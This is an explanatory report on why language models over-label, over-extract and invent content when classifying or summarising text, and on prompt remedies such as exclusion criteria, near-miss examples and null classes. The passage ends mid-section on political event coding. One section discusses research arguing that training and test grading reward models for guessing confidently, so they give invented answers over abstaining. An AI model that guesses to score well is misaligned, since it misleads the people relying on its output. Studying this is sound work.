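# Prompt instructions that stop language models from over-labelling and inventing content

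## What over-generation is and how a classifier prompt is built

Over-generation is language model output that contains more labels, values or claims than the source text supports. It occurs when people use a model to classify texts, extract particular values from them, or summarise them. In classification, it takes the form of over-labelling, where the model assigns labels that do not apply. A prompt is the text a model receives as input, including any instructions. Prompt writers try to prevent over-generation by listing cases that do not count, showing examples of wrong answers, and adding general reminders such as "do not invent".

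### From predicting text to labelling it

A large language model computes how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain this to social scientists as an enlarged logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. A regression weighs a handful of predictors and turns the sum into a probability. A language model computes thousands of features of the input, which form a vector h, and holds a weight vector w for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token t is then

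P(next token = t) = exp(w_t · h) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the input asks for a student's goal to be classified as specific or vague, the most probable continuation is normally one of those two words, and the text predictor has become a classifier. Fang and colleagues attach a warning to this: the most likely continuation need not be the correct label.

The form of the prompt depends on the model. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) explains that a base model, which has learned only to continue text, needs a prompt whose continuation will contain the answer. An instruction-following model has had further training on requests, so it can take the question directly. Its prompt usually has a system message that gives the task, the allowed classes and the answer format, followed by a user message with the text to classify.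 A prompt is called few-shot if it includes a few sample texts with their correct labels, and zero-shot if it includes none.

Prompts also differ in how many labels they permit. *Ticket routing*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contains a prompt for customer-support messages with the rule that a request may have "ONLY ONE applicable intent". Under this rule, the model can still pick the wrong label, or pick one where none fits, but it cannot assign several. The prompt for news stories in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) ends with an open question, "What topic labels apply?", which doesn't limit the number of labels.

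An extractor fills in a form. The prompt lists the fields, often as a JSON schema (a machine-readable description of the fields and their types), and the model enters what it finds in the document. It over-generates when it enters a value in a field that should be empty. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models fill in such forms from PDF files, distinguishes between fields that have a value, fields that are explicitly null, and fields that are missing from the output. The error is an omission if the model leaves out a field whose value is in the document, and a hallucination if it supplies a value where the correct entry is null. An omission loses true information, while a hallucination passes false information to whatever system reads the form.

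Summaries have neither a label list nor a form, so their claims are counted individually. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses a language model to split each summary into small factual statements and check each one against the source. The hallucination score is the share of unsupported statements in each response, averaged over all responses. The researchers checked 100 statements from summaries by hand, and the model's verdicts agreed with theirs on 91.

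### The parcel example

Suppose a shop receives this message: "The parcel came two days late. The driver apologised." The prompt allows any number of four labels: late delivery, damaged goods, rude staff and refund request. The model returns late delivery, rude staff and refund request, and enters 20 euros in the refund amount field. Its summary reads "An angry customer wants compensation."

Only late delivery has a basis in the message. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the model assigned. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either is low.

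- Precision = 1 correct label / 3 assigned labels = 1/3
- Recall = 1 correct label assigned / 1 correct label in all = 1
- F1 = 2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5

A shop that measured only recall would find nothing wrong with this answer. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which tests language models on spotting illicit transactions, measures surplus more directly with the over-prediction ratio, which is the number of predicted cases divided by the number of true ones. The ratio is 3 in the parcel example. If the model gets at least one case right, the ratio also equals recall divided by precision, here 1 divided by 1/3.

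The choice of measure can change which answer looks better. *Error Understanding in Program Code* (2026) reports several scores, including Hamming loss, which is the share of all label decisions that are wrong. The model got two of the four decisions on the parcel wrong, so its loss is 0.5. An empty answer would have missed the one real complaint, but that would have been its only wrong decision, for a lower loss of 0.25.

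Macro-F1 computes F1 for each label over many messages and averages the results with equal weight, so over-labelling a rare label lowers the score sharply. If 2 messages in 100 ask for a refund and the model labels 20 as refund requests, including those 2, precision for that label is 0.1, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.18. Even if the late delivery label scores 0.9, macro-F1 across the two labels is only 0.54.

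None of this covers messages that deserve no label. Suppose the shop also receives ten notes like "The parcel came on Tuesday, thanks." The right answer to each is "none of these applies", the null class. If the model gives that answer to six notes and assigns a complaint label to the other four, the recall of the null class is 0.6. The hallucination rate on the null class is 1 minus that recall, or 0.4.

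The measure comes from Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement*. The task is to name the relation between two terms in a sentence, or to give a null answer if there is none. They ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from 2024 with 14 billion parameters, on a collection of scientific texts with 1,475 unrelated pairs. The model gave the null answer for only 45 of these pairs, a hallucination rate of 96.9 percent. All of its null answers were correct.

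Yang and colleagues also scored the same model on a test with only related pairs. Precision on the relation labels was 38.5 percent on that test and 16.2 percent when unrelated pairs and the null answer were included, while recall hardly changed (36.8 and 38.5 percent). So a test set in which every text has a correct label will hide much of the over-labelling that the same prompt produces on ordinary mail.

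### Contradicting the source and adding to it

Researchers classify unsupported content in generated text by its relation to the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definitions. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 but the article dates it to 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The survey's example is a summary stating that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, when the article does not mention China's trials.

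"The parcel came on time" would be an intrinsic hallucination in the shop's case, because it contradicts the message. The hallucinations the model actually produced are all extrinsic. The message doesn't rule out an angry customer or a wish for 20 euros, but it gives no evidence of either. Rude staff is a closer call because an apology suggests the driver was polite, but a driver can be rude and then apologise, so the label is unsupported rather than contradicted. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) brought the two terms into wide use through its study of unfaithful news summaries. It exempts paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document, so "The delivery missed its date" would not count as a hallucination.

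A statement can be true and still unfaithful to its source. Suppose the customer had phoned the shop the day before and asked for money back. "The customer wants compensation" would then be true, but the message still would not support it. Maynez and colleagues found a real case in summaries of an article about a candidate for mayor of London. The article did not give the year of the election, but one model's summary correctly gave it as 2016. Even a statement that contradicts its source can be true. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address.

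Whether true additions should count as errors depends on the purpose. Maynez and colleagues accept them in a summary if they make it better. Ravichander and colleagues count every fact that the source does not entail, true or not. In Liu and colleagues' formal definition, a claim can be true, false or unknown relative to whatever serves as the standard of truth, and only a false claim makes the output a hallucination. If that standard doesn't settle what the customer wants, "wants compensation" would be unknown and would not count as a hallucination. For labelling, Ravichander and colleagues' stricter rule seems right. A shop that counts refund requests in its mail needs to know what customers wrote, so labelling a request that isn't in the message makes the count wrong even if the customer does want a refund.

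The definitions have also changed, which makes rates from different papers hard to compare. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. It counts content the input doesn't support as "intrinsic", so the invented refund request would be intrinsic.

A summary can also go beyond its source by overgeneralising, which means keeping the subject of a claim but widening its scope. For example, a summary might turn one late parcel into "the shop delivers late".

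### The parts of a classifier prompt

Social scientists wrote labelling rules for people long before they wrote them for models. A codebook contains these rules and the definitions coders need to label a text. *The Impact of Cybervictimization on the Self-Management of Chronic Conditions*, an interview study, shows the traditional layout, with a label, a description, notes on where to use the label and where not to, and an example. Prompt writers have adopted this layout almost unchanged. The table shows these parts for one label from the parcel example.

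| Part | Purpose | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Label name | The exact string the model should return | refund request |
| Definition | The meaning of the label in this project | "The customer asks the shop for money back." |
| Inclusion rule | Less obvious cases that qualify | "Assign it also when the customer asks for only part of the price." |
| Exclusion criterion | Cases that do not qualify, even if they look similar | "Do not assign it when the customer only complains." |
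| Positive example | A text that gets the label | "Please return the 6 euros I paid for express delivery." |
| Negative example | A text that does not get the label | "I paid for express delivery and still waited two extra days." |
| Fallback class | A place for texts that fit no specific label | "If the complaint fits no label above, answer Other." |
| Output reminder | The form of the answer | "Return only label names from the list, with commas between them." |

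The negative example in the table is a near-miss that involves money and a complaint but no refund request, so it marks the boundary of the label. "What are your opening hours?" would also be a negative example, but it would do little to clarify that boundary.

"Other" is for complaints that fit none of the named categories, such as one about the shop's website. The null class, "none of these applies", is for messages that contain no complaint, such as the thank-you note. Many prompts merge the two, and some have neither. Anthropic's sample prompt for support tickets names three intents without definitions or exclusions, and relies on worked examples to show what they mean. It has no "none" option, so every message must go under one of the three, the broadest of which is "Support, Feedback, Complaint".

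Longer, codebook-style prompts go back at least to Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*. They collected instructions that researchers had written for paid online workers and arranged them in a common scheme, with a definition, "things to avoid", points of emphasis and caution, and positive and negative examples with reasons. Each task had an average of 4.9 positive examples and 2.2 negative ones. The team wrote some of the negative examples themselves because the original instructions often had few or none. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, gave the scheme the form that the table follows, with a "clarification" for what else belongs in a class and a "negative clarification" for what does not. They applied it to real codebooks, including one on political violence in Pakistan.

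When a label is an everyday word, a definition helps the model apply the research concept instead of the colloquial meaning. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes one for this purpose. Its template asks for a definition of at most ten words, followed by the cases that count as Yes, the cases that count as No, and the borderline cases.

Some instructions are not tied to a particular label. Fang and colleagues' sample prompt for scoring students' goals has a section headed "what not to do", with lines such as "Never apply personal opinion or assumptions outside the rubric criteria". This is a general reminder to be accurate, whereas an output reminder only specifies the form of the answer. The same prompt also includes a rule to score unclear goals at the lower end. In the parcel example, the equivalent would be "if in doubt, leave the label out", which trades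 some recall for precision.

Prompt writers disagree about which of these parts reduces over-generation. Even the definition's effect is uncertain, because Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* that models rarely follow a definition when researchers attach it to a different label name. Some prompt writers want to spell out the exclusions, with near-misses to show where each label stops applying. Others would state what qualifies precisely enough that no list of exclusions is needed. A third group thinks wording alone is not enough and that the prompt should require a different form of output, such as a quotation from the text for every label, which a person or a program can check.

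## Why models assign labels that do not apply

Whether an exclusion list, a better definition or a different output format helps depends partly on why the model over-labels. The best-documented finding is that models often fail to answer "none of these applies" when that is correct. The reasons are less certain, and researchers have proposed several. Most of the measurements come from models released between 2020 and 2024, so the rates may differ for late-2026 models. This report later discusses two other suspected causes, with the remedies aimed at them: forms that require a value in every field, and preconceptions about a label from training.

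### Models that rarely answer "none"

Most of the evidence comes from relation extraction, the task of naming the relation between two terms. In many datasets most pairs are unrelated, so the correct answer is usually "no relation".

*Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, reported many interactions that were not there. In one test, the model had to decide which of four kinds of interaction a sentence reported between two drugs, or answer "none". Each prompt included up to five labelled examples, which a search program chose from a pool of 100 for their similarity to the test sentence. GPT-3 correctly identified 48.6 percent of the interactions, but only 9.6 percent of those it reported were correct. It therefore reported about five times as many interactions as the sentences contained.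 In a similar test on chemicals and proteins, it reported about 4.3 times as many. GPT-3 rarely answered "none" on the drug data, although that was the correct answer for most of the pairs.

The experiment's design probably explains part of this surplus. The researchers spread the 100 examples evenly over the relation types, but "none" dominates the test set, so the examples made interactions look more common than they are. Smaller models trained on the same examples also over-predicted. The best of them, RoBERTa-large, had a recall of 77.9 percent, about three times its precision of 25.5 percent.

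The team also used LIME, which removes words from the input and records how the prediction changes, to find which words GPT-3 relied on. One sentence lists clarithromycin and nelfinavir among several drugs that inhibit the same enzyme and "would be expected to behave similarly", but it reports no interaction between the two. RoBERTa-large correctly found no interaction, relying on the words that introduce the drugs as examples of one class. GPT-3 reported an interaction, relying on "expected to behave similarly", which has nothing to do with the pair. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues suggest that particular words often signal a real relation, whereas recognising that there is none requires understanding the sentence's structure, though a handful of sentences is too few to establish this.

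A separate experiment tested whether GPT-3 could learn from examples when to give an empty answer. The task was to list the diseases named in a sentence, and GPT-3 listed too few rather than too many. The researchers started with a prompt containing one sentence that names a disease and one that does not, then added another sentence without a disease. The average probability of an empty answer rose from 19.4 to 49.1 percent for test sentences without a disease, and almost as much, from 15.8 to 40.9 percent, for those that named one. The extra example mostly made GPT-3 more likely to give an empty answer whether or not the sentence named a disease.

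Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-RE*, called the avoidance of null answers "overpredicting". They tested text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, on four datasets in which the share of unrelated pairs varied widely. They compared prompts with randomly chosen examples, balanced across the labels, with prompts whose examples had relations similar to the test pair's. A smaller model trained on the relation task selected the similar examples.

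| Collection | Unrelated pairs | F1, random examples | F1, matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval (general text) | 17.4% | 70.0 | 91.9 |
| TACRED (news and web text) | 79.4% | 32.5 | 72.1 |
| SciERC (AI research abstracts) | 90.2% | 17.9 | 69.0 |
| ACE05 (news, broadcasts and forums) | 95.6% | 9.0 | 68.7 |

With random examples, F1 falls steadily as the share of unrelated pairs rises. The collections also differ in subject and in their lists of relations, so the table alone cannot show that the unrelated pairs cause the drop. Wan and colleagues therefore removed the unrelated pairs from SemEval and SciERC and scored the methods again. Putting those pairs back lowered the scores more on SciERC, where unrelated pairs make up nine tenths of the data, than on SemEval.

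Matched examples reduced the problem because the examples chosen for an unrelated pair now tended to be unrelated pairs too. But the GPT-3 model was still worse at recognising unrelated pairs than a small model trained for the task. The researchers attribute this to the definition of the null class, which often covers terms that do have a relation, but not one on the list. In the parcel shop, "Your website crashed when I paid" is a real complaint that fits none of the four labels. Because it is a complaint, a model may choose the nearest label instead of "none". This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately.

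The 96.9 percent hallucination rate mentioned earlier for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was on SciERC. Yang and colleagues ran the model on seven more collections with the same kind of plain prompt. The rate averaged 80.7 percent across all eight and was lowest on TACRED, at 55.6 percent. On one collection of news text, the model never recognised an unrelated pair.

The surplus labels were also unevenly distributed. Of the 1,955 wrong relation labels on the full SciERC test, 851 were "evaluate-for", although only 92 pairs have that relation. The model was not simply defaulting to the most common label, "used-for", which was correct for 543 pairs but wrongly assigned only 198 times. It helps to count errors by label before adding exclusions to a prompt, since one or two labels may account for most of the surplus.

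The remedy, called DEPTH, has two stages. In the first, a grammar parser finds the shortest chain of grammatical links between the two terms, and the language model shortens the sentence to the part around that chain. For the terms "methodology" and "accuracy", a long sentence about a term aggregation system becomes "This paper proposes a new methodology to improve accuracy." The model then labels the pair using the shortened sentence and a description of the link. In the second stage, the model checks the labels for all pairs in the sentence for omissions, contradictions and mistakes.

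DEPTH also retrains the model by reinforcement learning. A second model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring model receives only the task, the shortened sentence, the pair, a description of their link and the chosen label. This prevents it from rewarding irrelevant features such as a long explanation. The table compares hallucination rates on unrelated pairs for the full method and simpler alternatives, all using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

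| Method | SciERC | Average of eight collections |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 96.9% | 80.7% |
| Prompt with definitions and examples | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled data | 56.8% | 42.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 31.4% | 23.1% |
| DEPTH | 12.6% | 7.9% |

A better prompt removed about a third of the errors on average, and most of the remaining improvement required retraining. The reinforcement learning took about four and a half days. Removing the second stage of DEPTH raised the SciERC rate only from 12.6 to 15.1 percent, while removing the parser raised it to 21.9 percent and removing the restricted scoring model raised it to 31.4 percent. DEPTH therefore shows that a model can learn to recognise unrelated pairs, but not that a prompt alone can achieve this.

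Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has five times as many parameters but did little better with the plain prompt. Its rate on SciERC was still 86.9 percent. It responded better to the longer prompt, which lowered the rate to 33.4 percent.

Zhang, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2023), in *Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors*, instead attribute the poor results to how rarely models are trained on relation extraction. It makes up less than 1 percent of the tasks in the collections used to train models to follow instructions, compared with 12 to 15 percent for question answering. The researchers rewrote each possible relation as a statement and asked the model to choose among them, as in a multiple-choice question. Averaged over four datasets, this raised the F1 of text-davinci-003 from 47.6 to 55.8, and that of FLAN-T5 XXLarge, an open model from Google, from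 46.5 to 55.1.

However, a higher F1 does not necessarily mean fewer surplus labels. With the new format, text-davinci-003's over-prediction ratio on TACRED fell from about 1.9 to 1.6, but FLAN-T5 XXLarge's rose from 0.9 to 2.0. Unfamiliarity may explain why models are bad at relation extraction without explaining why they over-label. It also cannot explain the original GPT-3 results, because that model had no instruction training.

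Not all language models avoid the null answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested an older method based on small summarisation models. Without task-specific training, these models output "none" for nearly every SemEval sentence and scored an F1 of zero.

### Writing one label at a time

A prompt that allows several labels gives the model more opportunities to add a wrong one. The model usually writes the labels as a list, and it chooses each label after reading the text and the labels already on the list. The probability of a list with two labels is therefore a product of three probabilities:

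P(late delivery, rude staff, stop) = P(late delivery | message) × P(rude staff | message, late delivery) × P(stop | message, late delivery, rude staff)

A conventional multi-label classifier gives every label its own probability between 0 and 1. These probabilities need not add up to 1, so all of them can be low. A language model's next-token probabilities, by contrast, must add up to 1 at every step.

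Suppose the model has written "late delivery" and then a comma, which normally means that another label follows. If the terms exp(w · h) for rude staff, refund request and damaged goods are in the ratio 10:5:1, the labels get about 62, 31 and 6 percent of the probability. With that ratio, the shares are the same whether all three labels fit the message well or none does. The best chance to avoid an extra label is one step earlier, when the model either writes the comma or stops.

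In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) measured these probabilities for every label at each step. They tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, using prompts with ten labelled examples. The texts included tweets with eleven possible emotions, online comments labelled for emotions or moral values, and descriptions of objects in boxes.

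The larger models and those with further training put nearly all the probability on one label at a time. On the tweets, the smaller base model most often gave its top label a probability of around 40 percent, while the 70-billion-parameter instruction-following model often gave its top label close to 100 percent. When the model wrote the next label, it again put nearly all the probability on one label.

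If the probabilities at the first step reflected a judgement about the whole set of labels, the label with the second-highest probability should usually come next. On the tweets, when a model wrote another label, it was not that one between 48.1 and 69.2 percent of the time, depending on the model. When the second-ranked label did not come next, it usually never appeared. A label's probability could also rise from almost zero at one step to almost one at the next. Users therefore cannot read the probabilities at the first step as the model's confidence in each label.

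It was just as hard to predict when a model would stop, because the probabilities looked much the same whether it was about to finish or add more labels. On the tweets, the second most likely label even had a higher probability in some of the larger models when they were about to stop.

The number of labels also depended on the examples in the prompt. Ma and colleagues varied how many of the ten examples had several labels, and the share of answers with several labels rose and fell roughly with that number. This is their most direct evidence on over-labelling, because it means the prompt can change the number of labels given to the same texts. If a shop's examples all have two or three labels, the model may give two or three labels to a message that deserves one.

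The study shows that these models choose labels one after another, but it does not count surplus labels. Two of its results suggest that later labels may be more likely to be wrong. The second label was less accurate than the first. In the two 8-billion-parameter models for which the researchers measured attention (how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction), an average token in the list of labels received at least eight times as much attention as an average token in the rest of the prompt. A wrong label early in the list might therefore encourage related wrong labels, though the experiments did not test this.

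If writing labels in sequence were the main cause of errors, asking about each label separately should help. The researchers tested this with the 70-billion-parameter model by presenting one label at a time and asking whether it was "reasonable". F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on one collection and fell from 0.59 to 0.51 on another. On one of their measures, the model's probabilities matched human annotators' judgements much better, but its choice of labels did not consistently improve. The models do write labels in sequence, and this may cause some surplus labels, but how much it contributes is unknown.

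### Reading too much into the text

Neither explanation reveals much about how a wrong label relates to the text. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (Liu, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a system that labels passages from biology articles with concepts from an ontology, a structured catalogue of terms. One model, Llama-3-8B, breaks the passage into short claims and names the biological processes involved. A program matches these names to catalogue entries, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, filters and corrects the resulting list.

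In 20 randomly chosen passages, the researchers examined 104 labels that counted as false positives because they were missing from the reference labels. For 18 of them (17.3 percent), the passage supported the label and the reference was incomplete. One was "photoreceptor cell outer segment organization", for a passage about the light-sensing cells of the eye. Human annotators labelled the passage in 2010, but the concept entered the catalogue only in 2011. A team that assumed the reference labels were complete would have counted these 18 labels as model errors and might have written instructions that excluded correct labels.

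Liu, Nishida and colleagues, in *Understanding False Positives in Ontology-Grounded Concept Recognition*, a companion paper, sorted the other 86 labels into five types.

| Type of error | What the model does | Example | Share of the 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context over-generalisation | Treats one observation as evidence of a broader process | "Animal organ development", for a passage about one part of the light-sensing cells | 29.8% |
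| Inferential overreach | Adds a cause or mechanism that the text does not state | "Apoptotic process" (programmed cell death), because the text says that cells degenerate | 26.9% |
| Lexical triggering | Reacts to a keyword | "Male gonad development", because the text mentions the testis | 10.6% |
| Granularity mismatch | Picks a related concept at the wrong level of detail | "Photoreceptor cell development", where the text supports a concept about the cell's outer segment | 10.6% |
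| Semantic scope shift | Picks a different kind of process | A memory process, where the text describes learning | 4.8% |

Both papers describe these percentages as shares of the true errors, but they add up only as shares of all 104 labels. Among the 86 true errors, over-generalisation accounts for about 36 percent and inferential overreach for about 33 percent. These two make up more than two thirds of the true errors, so most of the wrong labels began with something in the passage.

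The "rude staff" label in the parcel example is inferential overreach. The message says the driver apologised, and the model adds a reason for the apology. An exclusion such as "do not assign this label because of an apology alone" would target that step. A general reminder would not identify it, and this system's instructions for producing claims and concepts both already contained one, "make sure not to add any information".

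The system's design probably also contributed to the errors. During filtering, GPT-4o-mini sorted the concepts into four groups. One group was for concepts that the passage does not logically require but an expert could plausibly infer. The system discarded only irrelevant concepts, so it kept this group, including some inferences that the researchers later counted as overreach. The matching program could also attach a reasonable name from the model to the wrong catalogue entry. The percentages therefore describe one system on 20 passages, and another prompt could produce a different mix.

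People make the same kinds of mistakes. The human reference labels included "visual perception" for a passage that describes a "visual boundary" between the skin on a mouse's back and belly, and "parturition" (birth) for a passage that only mentions "postnatal" skin. Liu and colleagues removed both labels from their corrected reference.

### Training and tests that reward an answer

A more general explanation is that developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue this about factual questions. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

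Part of their explanation concerns the initial training on large amounts of text. The researchers compare writing a correct statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible but wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text on average. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V| / |E| is tiny. A model also can't work out one person's birthday from other people's birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

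This result has limited relevance to labelling. The message itself shows whether a customer asks for a refund, so the model does not need to have memorised an arbitrary fact. The mathematics also covers errors that occur because a model represents the task poorly, such as miscounting the letters in a word. Some labelling errors may have this cause, but it would not explain why the errors are so often extra labels.

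Most tests reward guessing because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0, so even an unlikely guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rate an honest "I don't know" below an answer with some invented content.

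They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point. An answer with a 30 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model does better to abstain. With t = 0, the formula gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading, and guessing pays again.

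This is hard to apply to labels because "none of these applies" is a claim about the text, unlike "I don't know", and a grader gives it full credit when it is correct. Right-or-wrong grading therefore does not by itself discourage models from answering "none". On a test made up mostly of unrelated pairs, a model would score well by giving that answer very often.

If a test contains no null cases, "none" is always the wrong answer. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues point to an earlier GPT-3 experiment on form filling that left out every example in which there was nothing to extract. Yang and colleagues complain that most relation extraction methods rarely emphasise or rigorously test the ability to say "no". If developers train or select models on such tests, the grading argument would apply to labelling too. This is still a conjecture, because none of these studies traces a model's surplus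 labels to the tests its developers used.

The original GPT-3 is evidence that grading is not the whole explanation, because it rarely answered "none" on the drug data even though it had no later training to follow instructions or please human raters. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a web summary of the paper, also limits the claim, stating that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but that most of them encourage guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) repeats the main argument, again about confident falsehoods rather than labels.

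The Qwen2.5 results show that rewards can change the behaviour. Standard reinforcement learning on labelled relation data more than halved the average hallucination rate that remained with the better prompt. This fits the idea that models answer "none" more readily when training rewards it, but it does not prove that rewarding them for assigning a label caused the original problem.

Training on human preferences may also encourage models to assign labels that do not apply. Developers often train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so models learn to sound certain. The same training could lead a model to choose a specific label over "none", but the review's evidence concerns ordinary answers rather than labelling.

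*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic theory, based on a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. The proof does not establish how often errors occur on a particular task, so it cannot explain why one prompt produces more surplus labels than another. The paper also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably good at estimating whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are correct. A model may therefore assign a label despite having some indication that the label is doubtful. A rule such as "assign a label only if you are more than 90 percent confident" is meant to use that indication, but Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would follow such a threshold.

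## The case for exclusion lists and negative examples

Most of the wrong labels on the biology passages were based on something in the text, and a general reminder does not specify which inferences to avoid. An exclusion list identifies texts that seem to qualify for a label but do not. This is the main argument for defining the limits of each label in the prompt.

### Why a definition leaves the boundary open

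A definition describes the typical cases of a concept. "The customer asks the shop for money back" is enough to recognise "I want my money back", but it gives little help with a customer who would accept a voucher or who asks how refunds work. Positive examples have a similar weakness, because a single example usually fits several rules. Suppose the prompt's only example of a refund request is "Please return the 6 euros I paid for express delivery." The table lists four rules that fit this example and shows which ones a model could discard after seeing each of three further messages marked as "not a refund request".

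| Possible rule | "What are your opening hours?" | "I paid for express delivery and still waited two extra days." | "The vase is broken. Please send another one." |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer mentions a payment | Keep | Discard | Keep |
| The customer is unhappy with an order | Keep | Discard | Discard |
| The customer asks the shop to put something right | Keep | Keep | Discard |
| The customer asks the shop for money back | Keep | Keep | Keep |

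The question about opening hours eliminates none of the four rules, because all four already exclude it. The two near-misses together eliminate every rule except the intended one. A language model does not literally work through a list of rules, but the table shows why a near-miss is more informative than a random negative example.

The idea of teaching with negative examples is older than language models. Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT thesis described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from structures made of toy blocks. One negative example, a near-miss, was an arch in every respect except that its two uprights touched. Because only that feature was wrong, the program could add the rule that the uprights must not touch.

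A near-miss covers one text, whereas an exclusion criterion gives the reason and so applies to texts that the prompt does not show. For the refund request label, the two could read as follows:

- Exclusion criterion: "Do not assign this label just because a parcel was late, damaged or expensive. The customer must ask for money. A request for a replacement or a voucher does not count."
- Near-miss: "The vase is broken. Please send another one." This is not a refund request, because the customer wants a vase and not money.

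The first sentence of the criterion targets the error in the parcel example, where the model inferred a refund request from a late delivery. The rule about vouchers records a policy decision. Another shop might count vouchers as refunds because they cost it money. The model can't infer such decisions from the label's name or ordinary meaning, so the prompt has to state them.

Human coders need such rules too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students in political science independently labelled the same texts. When the researchers clarified an underspecified codebook, the human coders agreed more with one another and with the more capable language models. The result does not separate the effect of exclusions from that of other clarifications, but it suggests that some apparent labelling errors come from unspecified boundaries.

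### Guidelines for finding names

Early evidence that models can use such guidelines came from entity recognition, the task of finding names of a given type in a text. *GoLLIE* (2023) fine-tuned a model to follow guidelines originally written for human annotators. The model did better on unfamiliar tasks than earlier systems that did not use the guidelines. Its prompts look like Python code, with each label as a class and the label's guidelines as a comment.

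In *Show Less, Instruct More*, Zamai, Zugarini and colleagues (2024) used guidelines in ordinary prose. Their system, SLIMER, asks for one type of name at a time and gives the model a short definition of the type and guidelines on what to label and what not to label. GPT-3.5 wrote the definitions and guidelines. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with and without these additions. Average F1 across seven collections was 54.0 with them and 51.3 without. Scores rose on all seven collections, though by no more than half a point on two.

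*SLIMER-IT* (Zamai, Rigutini and colleagues, 2024), the Italian version, has a clear example of a written exclusion. The guidelines in its prompt for mythological entities warn against labelling real historical or literary figures such as Alexander the Great, whom a model might otherwise include because of the legends about him. They also note that Diana can be either a Roman goddess or an ordinary first name.

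The researchers trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with and without the definition and guidelines. For people, places and organisations in news text, which were in the training data, the additions changed F1 by −0.6 to +2.8 points. For types absent from the training data, such as diseases, vehicles and mythological entities, F1 rose by 3 to 6 points for three of the models and by more than 23 points for the two based on Llama 3. Written guidelines therefore seem to matter most when a label is new to the model, as a shop's own categories often are.

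These experiments do not show how much the exclusions contributed, because the definition and the guidelines always appeared together. The gains in F1 could come from finding more names as well as from inventing fewer. Guidelines also do not guarantee a good result. On a collection of financial documents with entirely new entity types, SLIMER scored 45.3, while GoLLIE, retrained on the same base model and entity types as SLIMER, scored 15.2. That was hardly better than the 14.4 scored by GNER, which used no guidelines.

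### Boundary rules for political events

Political event coding is a harder test, because many of its labels differ only in details. Researchers use it to turn news reports into records of who did what to whom. One widely used scheme labels an activist's announcement of a hunger strike against the security forces "threaten", carrying out the strike "protest", and ending it after negotiations "yield". A model that gives all three reports the same label because they mention a hunger strike will get at least two of them wrong.

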